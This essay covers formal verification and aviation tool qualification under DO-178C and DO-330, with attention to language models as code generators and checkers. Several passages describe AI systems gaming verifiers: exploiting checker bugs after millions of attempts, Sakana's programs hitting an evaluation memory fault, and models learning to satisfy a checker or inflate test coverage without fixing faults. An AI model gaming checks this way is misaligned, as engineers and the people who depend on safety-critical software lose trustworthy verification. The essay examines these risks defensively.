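If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the sorting example shows how easy it is to leave out a requirement.

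A proof may also be about a copy of the program rather than the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for writing proofs. A second agent reviewed each translation and its proofs, and had accepted 4,071 functions by early November. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. The only evidence that each translation matches the real function is the review and tests on tens of thousands of inputs. If 30,000 independent tests show no difference, the two could still disagree on up to 0.01% of inputs of the kind tested, and the proof would be wrong about the real program on those inputs.

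Proving facts about the compiled program removes some of this uncertainty. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors that a proof about the source code wouldn't cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the entire run of a compiled Linux program on an x86 processor, the type in most personal computers. The proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it does assume that the researchers described the processor and the operating system correctly.

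Such assumptions have failed before. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reported 16 bugs in three formally verified systems for coordinating several computers. The bugs came from mistakes in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that linked the systems to the rest of the computer. The researchers found none in the coordination methods that the proofs covered, but users could still lose data. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

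The checker can be wrong too, although Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, because the checker is small and has itself been verified. In 2020, researchers who work on Rocq, then called Coq, reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a bug, but an AI system that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one is more likely to. Sakana's programs hit the memory fault in their evaluation code in this way. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the proof through a second checker written by different people. They should also have the checker list every assumption behind the proof, in case the author added one that makes the result trivial.

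OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use chip-design software as a professional engineer does. This training should make the model better at using checking tools, but it could also teach the model to exploit their faults. A company that uses the model's designs would therefore have good reason to run the final check with another supplier's software.

### Heat, power and leaked secrets

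Equivalence checking treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1, like the logic simulators that would have misjudged Thompson's circuit. Two circuits can give identical outputs and still differ in speed, power use and where they get hot. A rewrite that packs busy gates closely together may overheat part of the chip. Timing analysis and other physical checks before manufacture cover many of these effects, but only those engineers have thought to model.

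One property that engineers may overlook is how much a circuit reveals about the data it handles. An attacker who measures the power consumption of a bank card's chip can sometimes work out its secret key. To prevent this, designers may split each secret bit into two bits that look random on their own. They store a secret bit a as a₀ and a₁, chosen so that a₀ XOR a₁ equals a, and store b in the same way. To calculate ab, the chip can combine the pieces in four pairs and mix in a fresh random bit r, working from left to right:

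r XOR a₀b₀ XOR a₀b₁ XOR a₁b₀ XOR a₁b₁

This takes eight gates, and no wire carries a, b or ab. A shorter circuit gives the same output with four gates:

r XOR (a₀ XOR a₁)(b₀ XOR b₁)

The two circuits agree on all 32 inputs, so the shorter one passes an equivalence check. But it recombines the pieces first, so one of its wires carries the secret bit a. A model rewarded for reducing area while preserving the outputs would choose the shorter circuit and remove the protection. An engineer who knew why the longer circuit had eight gates would reject the change.

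Engineers can add a formal check that no single wire depends on a secret. Passing it proves the design secure against an attack that measures one wire, but not against one that combines measurements from several wires or uses an effect the check leaves out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from circuits and programs to the effects of AI systems on the physical world. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

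- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model may include uncertainty. For an AI-designed crane controller, the world model would cover the crane's motion, the loads and the wind. The specification might require that the load never swing over a footpath, and the verifier would have to prove that the chance of a violation is below, for example, one in a billion per hour. Nobody would need to understand the controller or trust the AI system that designed it.

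Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods. Let ε be the probability of harm according to the world model, and let q be the probability that the model leaves out something that matters. The overall probability of harm can then be as high as

q + (1 − q)ε

If ε is one in a billion and q is 1%, this comes to about 1%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change the result. To reduce q, the engineers need evidence that the model matches the real crane, and most of that evidence comes from measurements and tests. The limits of testing therefore still apply, although tests of a model can support conclusions about many designs at once.

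Searching for the best controller could also make q larger. The search tends to exploit errors in the world model, just as it would exploit errors in a simulator, and a proof based on that model would still confirm that the controller is safe. If the model leaves out cable stretch, for example, the search may select a controller that is safe only when the cable doesn't stretch.

This difficulty is smaller for digital chips because engineers have spent decades making them behave like their logical models. They leave a wide gap between the voltages that count as 0 and 1, restrict designers to tested circuit cells, and test each chip for manufacturing defects. Few living systems behave so predictably. Suppose a company wants proof that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything dangerous. It could prove that the machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones.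 To prove that no other sequence is harmful, it would need an accurate model of what any piece of DNA could do in a human body, and nobody has one.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that every safety argument relies on some model of the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders examine its assumptions. A test report may rely on the same assumptions without listing them. Engineers can also require the proof to hold for several different world models, so that a mistake in one of them is less likely to matter.

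Dalrymple has also proposed monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, safer controller if the world stops matching the model. A crane, for example, could lower its load and stop if the cable stretched more than the model predicted. Monitoring helps less when harm comes too quickly or the product has no safe state to return to. An antenna in orbit can't change its shape if the model used to design it is wrong.

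## Qualifying design tools in aviation, including machine-learning generators

Proof checkers and code generators are programs too, so engineers who rely on one need evidence that they can trust it. Aviation has detailed rules about when a company must provide that evidence and how strong it must be. Committees wrote the rules with conventional tools in mind, but the rules also govern what an aircraft maker may do with code from a language model.

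The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to get software approved. The standard sorts software by the harm a failure could do. A failure of level A software could bring down the aircraft, while a failure of level D software would have only minor effects, such as a little extra work for the crew. A manufacturer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, most of which concern checking the software rather than writing it.

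### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. For example, a program that checks source code against the company's coding rules needs qualification if engineers rely on it instead of reading all the code for violations themselves. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's statement that the purpose of qualification is to show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, because the people who did the work before also made mistakes.

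How thoroughly a company must qualify a tool depends on the software's level and on what an error in the tool could do. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the full table of qualification levels, from 1 (the strictest) to 5.

| What an error in the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
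| Miss a fault, when the company also uses the tool's results to drop or reduce other processes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss a fault, when the tool replaces only the check it performs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same checking tool can fall in either of the last two rows. For example, a tool that proves a program never divides by zero needs only level 5 if a company uses it just to replace reading the code for such errors. If the company also skips the tests that would have fed zeros to the program, the tool needs level 4 for software at level A or B. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that DO-178C relies on several checks in a row, each of which may catch what the others miss, so a company that removes one depends more heavily on the tool.

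Qualification is much more lenient for checkers than for generators because a checker's mistake does harm only if the design already contains an error. This assumes that the two mistakes are largely unrelated.

### What DO-330 requires

A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. It can apply to any kind of tool, including those for designing systems or hardware, but each industry has to decide which tools need which level of qualification.

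At level 5, the company that uses the tool does nearly all the qualification work. It writes a document called the tool operational requirements, which states what it needs the tool to do, and tests that the tool does it under normal conditions on the computers where it will run. It must also check that these requirements cover the whole process the tool replaces, record the tool's exact version, and consider whether any known bugs affect the result. The company needs no records from the tool's developer, so it can qualify a checker it has bought.

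Level 4 requires more information about the tool's internals. The tool requirements must describe every function, including those the company won't use, and somebody must verify that the tool meets those requirements. If the supplier can't provide these records, the company can still qualify the checker at level 5, but then it can't drop the other processes. According to Pothon, a company can also qualify a checker at level 5, record its results over several years, and show that some later check never found anything the tool had missed. It can then ask to drop that check.

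At level 1, the developers must build the tool almost as carefully as they would build level A flight software. They need plans and coding standards, requirements at successive levels of detail, and reviews and tests at each stage. They must specify how the tool responds to each possible failure, so that it stops or gives a warning instead of producing wrong code. They must also test the outside routines that the tool uses, such as those that open files or allocate memory.

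A tool's qualification doesn't automatically carry over to the next aircraft. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes qualification, in both aviation and the car industry, as specific to one application and the user as fully responsible for it, although suppliers can help by selling a kit of documents and tests. A company can reuse an earlier qualification without new work only if the tool's version, requirements and operating environment are the same and the new project needs no stricter level of qualification.

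Even a good program checker may lack the documents needed to qualify it. *ESBMC* (2026) surveys a research tool of that name, which searches programs for errors by turning them into logical formulas. To qualify it, its developers would have to write operational requirements that state what it can and can't detect, plan its verification, set up a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control which version people use. The survey recommends freezing one version for certified projects and continuing research on another, as the makers of the code analyser Astrée and the compiler GNAT Pro have done. Somebody would then have to maintain the frozen version for decades.

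### A generator of flight-control code

A control law is the formula that turns pilots' commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers often draw it as a diagram of connected blocks. One block might double a signal, and the next might limit it to between −20 and +20 degrees. A code generator translates the diagram into source code, which engineers compile for the flight computer. If the generator left out the limit when translating some diagrams, it would put a fault into level A software.

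The company could qualify the generator at level 1. The tool requirements would have to include every translation rule, such as the code that each type of limit block becomes. The developers would verify that the rules are correct and test that the generator follows them. Engineers could then skip most of the reviews in which they compare the source code with the diagram, trace each line back to a block, and check the code against coding standards. They would still have to confirm that the generator had processed every diagram file, and calculate the program's longest running time and memory use, which they can do only once the code exists.

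The qualification covers only the translation from diagram to code. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code", where the model is the diagram. If the engineers drew the wrong limit, a qualified generator would reproduce it in the code.

The qualified generator can also reduce testing. In the most ambitious arrangement Pothon describes, the developers test the generator once on a representative set of diagrams, and the company counts those tests in place of testing each new program against its diagram.

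The company could instead leave the generator unqualified and treat its code as if a person had written it. Engineers would review all the code, checking that every block has been implemented and that no code lacks a corresponding block. They would write tests from the requirements, including some with abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they would also look for compiled instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code. This work requires no knowledge of the generator, so it would be the same for an evolutionary algorithm or a language model.

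Aircraft makers usually leave the compiler unqualified and test the compiled program instead. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) points out that verifying the source code doesn't count as verifying the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too.

An unqualified generator is much cheaper to use with a qualified checker. The checker might prove that the generated code matches the diagram, so that engineers don't have to compare them. It needs only level 5 qualification for this, even for level A software, or level 4 if the company also drops some tests.

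In this example with invented figures, verifying the generated code by hand takes 4 person-years per release. Qualifying the generator takes 20 person-years and leaves half a person-year of work per release. Qualifying a checker takes 1 person-year and leaves 1.5 person-years of work per release.

| Releases | All checks by hand | Qualified generator | Qualified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20.5 | 2.5 |
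| 5 | 20 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 31 |

Qualifying the generator saves work only if the company uses the same version for many releases. If the company had to repeat the qualification for a new version after every five releases, it would spend 22.5 person-years each time, more than if it had never qualified the generator.

Pothon lists what a company must settle before it relies on a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. The checker has to cover every objective that applies to the output, and engineers have to run it with suitable settings. The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker. No single mistake should affect both tools, so the company may need to use separate teams and different technical methods, and to take care with any code library that both tools use.

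### Structural coverage

Reviews and tests based on requirements can show that the software does what engineers asked for. To find code that does something else, DO-178C requires structural coverage analysis, which identifies which parts of the code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome independently.

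Suppose the software lets pilots use reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either the left or the right wheels are turning. Four tests are enough for level A.

| On the ground | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, which shows that this condition matters. The first and third differ only in the left wheels, and the last two only in the right wheels. Testing every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

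Engineers must write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. If tests of every requirement leave some code unused, the engineers have either missed a test, left out a requirement, or found code that nobody asked for. Coverage analysis, which identifies the unused code, is therefore one of the few routine checks aimed directly at unintended functions. A year of random testing would almost certainly miss a branch that acts only on one particular 64-bit input, but coverage analysis would probably expose it by listing the branch as never taken.

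A careful designer could avoid this by hiding the same behavior in a formula or a long table of numbers. The code that reads the table would run in every test, even if no test used the one dangerous entry. Coverage shows only that code ran, not that it gives the right result for every value. If the same language model writes the program and its tests, it can write a test for each branch whether or not a requirement calls for that branch. The engineers would see 100% coverage and learn little about unintended functions, so they also need to trace each test to a requirement.

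Structural coverage is almost meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers can still measure structural coverage for a program that a neural network wrote, because that program is ordinary code.

### A language model as the tool

A company that wanted to use a language model to generate flight-control code, without verifying the code, would have to qualify the model at level 1. It would have to meet four main requirements.

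The tool requirements would have to state the model's translation rules, but a language model has no list of such rules. A requirement that the model "turns control diagrams into correct code" would state only the goal. Engineers could not use it to work out which cases to test, the way they can with a rule for each type of block.

The model's output should also be repeatable. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) argues that such results don't really fit a process built around predictable tools. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, allowed companies to qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. A company could probably meet that condition by switching off the random choice and fixing the hardware and software, but this would not make the model predictable on new diagrams.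 A conventional generator applies one rule to every limit block of a given type, so a few correct translations are good evidence about the rest. A language model might translate a block differently because of a comment beside it. Even 1,000 independent translations without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.3%, or about nine errors in a program with 3,000 blocks.

Level 1 also requires a known development history. Engineers could document and review the short program that runs the network, but the network's behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers that training adjusted. Nobody wrote those numbers to meet a requirement, so there are no design decisions behind them to review. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, cites the training and the lack of an explanation for the model's decisions as further obstacles.

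Keeping a fixed version is the easiest requirement to meet, at least with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and store. A company that uses a model over the internet depends on the supplier to keep the old version running, perhaps for the decades an aircraft type stays in service. Repairs would be harder. Engineers who correct one rule in a conventional generator can work out which tests to repeat, but retraining a network may change its behavior everywhere, so they would have to repeat nearly all of them.

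The model therefore fails on its requirements and its history, even if the company solves the other two problems. It would fail for the same reasons even if it wrote better code than any human programmer.

A language model that only checks code would have a better chance of qualifying, because level 5 doesn't require a development history. The company would specify which faults the model must find and then test it. If the model found all 300 planted faults, it could still miss up to 1% of similar ones. Human reviewers may well miss more. Because the standard compares the tool with the process it replaces, a company could try to argue that the model is good enough. Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate how many faults such a tool would miss. If a related model had written the code, both models might overlook the same faults.

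Charrier concludes that engineers need to keep a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. *Culture Clashes* (2026) also warns that language models remain prone to errors as engineering tools. Under the ordinary rule, companies can still use an unqualified model if they verify all its output. They then need to record which requirements, code and tests came from a model and who checked each one. Otherwise, an unchecked AI-written test might count as evidence for AI-written code.

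EASA (2026) applies the same rule to AI tools in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators. It says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

For flight software, DO-178C's objectives define what full verification involves. But companies are starting to use AI for much broader design work. Beyond Aero, a French company developing a hydrogen-electric aircraft, unveiled an agentic engineering system in November, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026). No list like DO-178C's covers every choice such a system might make about a whole aircraft, so it is harder to say when engineers have fully verified its output.

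### Networks that fly and networks that design

Most of the new guidance on AI in aviation concerns machine learning inside the aircraft, such as a network that recognizes a runway in camera images, where the trained network is part of the product. When a language model writes flight-control code, only the code goes on the aircraft, and it is an ordinary program that engineers can read, trace and measure for coverage.

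A neural network on board an aircraft needs new kinds of evidence because engineers specify much of its behavior through examples instead of written requirements. Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough, handles new data and tolerates disturbances. EASA also started MLEAP, an EU-funded research project, to find ways to demonstrate these properties and show that the data are complete and representative. A company that used a language model to write conventional code would gain little from these methods unless it wanted to qualify the model itself.

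Regulators have begun cautiously. In the first American case, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a calculation that takes more computing power. The company chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and procedure. The FAA then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

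Even for networks that run on board the aircraft, regulators have to decide how much to judge the development process and how much to judge the finished network. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who wants credit for a training process that reliably produces safe networks must qualify the training software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on that software as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished network, whose parameters no longer change. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA similarly thinks the draft international standard puts too much emphasis on the development process. The FAA wants direct evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behavior outside the conditions it was designed for.

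### Where the rules stand

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which it describes as guidance for applicants until formal rules exist. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves generative AI, including large language models, for later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in parts of a system below levels A and B.

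EASA began formal rulemaking with a proposal published on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and again leaves generative AI for a later extension. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

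In June, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "AI-based tools" separately from the rulemaking and the concept paper in the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

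The FAA published its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The agency plans to work within existing rules where it can, start with less critical uses, and learn from individual projects before setting general requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will begin with learned AI. The agency also tells engineers not to personify AI, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and develop the system.

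The joint international standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow by mid-2027. The first edition will include only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. It applies to equipment that contains machine learning, so it will not cover how to qualify a language model that writes level A code.

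The draft ISO 22440, a standard from outside aviation on functional safety and AI systems, addresses AI tools more directly. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying them, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a June 2026 workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Aviation authorities would still have to decide whether to accept the draft's methods, because DO-330 leaves the criteria for qualification to each industry.

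### Qualifying the generator or trusting the checker

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) argues for trusting the tools that verify code. In its system, FORGE, a language model only drafts the code, and verification tools accept or reject it. Engineers write the requirements and the rules the tools apply. Without feedback from the tools, the model's drafts failed verification in every run, which is a strong reason not to rely on the model alone. The paper doesn't claim that its results amount to certification. A company would still need to qualify the verification tools, validate the requirements, and get an independent review of the case.

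This approach suits language models well. The company can replace the model whenever a better one appears without losing the qualification of its checkers.

The case for qualifying the generator is strongest where the checks are incomplete. A conventional generator follows fixed rules, so the same diagram always produces the same code, and every feature of the code can be traced to a rule. With an unqualified model, the accepted code could be any program that passes the checks, so even with a perfect checker, the model determines any property that the requirements don't mention.

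An imperfect checker also gives less protection when most drafts are bad. Suppose 99% of a model's drafts contain a dangerous fault, and the checker misses 1% of those while passing every sound draft. Out of 10,000 drafts, all 100 sound ones pass, but so do 99 of the 9,900 faulty ones. If the model keeps submitting drafts until one passes, the accepted draft has about a 50% chance of being faulty. To lower that chance to the 0.01% of the earlier example, in which only 1% of designs were dangerous, the checker could miss only about one faulty draft in a million.

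A model that learns from the checker's messages should produce better drafts, which would improve these odds. But it may also learn to satisfy the checker without removing the fault. The table of qualification levels does not account for this risk. A checker can qualify at level 5 whether it reviews a careful engineer's code or code that a model has revised repeatedly until the checker accepts it. Level 5 covers only normal conditions, and years of good results on human-written code are weak evidence of how often the checker would miss faults in code revised to pass it. Regulators would therefore have good reason to require a stricter level than 5 for a checker that an AI generator can query repeatedly, or to require a second checker that the model never uses.

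A company can also combine the two approaches by having the language model draw the control diagram and a qualified conventional generator turn it into code. Engineers would then review the model's output as a diagram, which is much shorter than the code and familiar to them. The qualified generator would translate the diagram without adding design decisions.

The language model could even write the conventional generator. DO-330 covers this case too, because it applies to tools used to build other tools. If nobody checked the model's output, the company would have to qualify the model at the generator's level, which would again be level 1. If engineers instead verified the new generator's rules and code to that standard, the model would need no qualification, and they could do most of the work once rather than for every program the generator produced.
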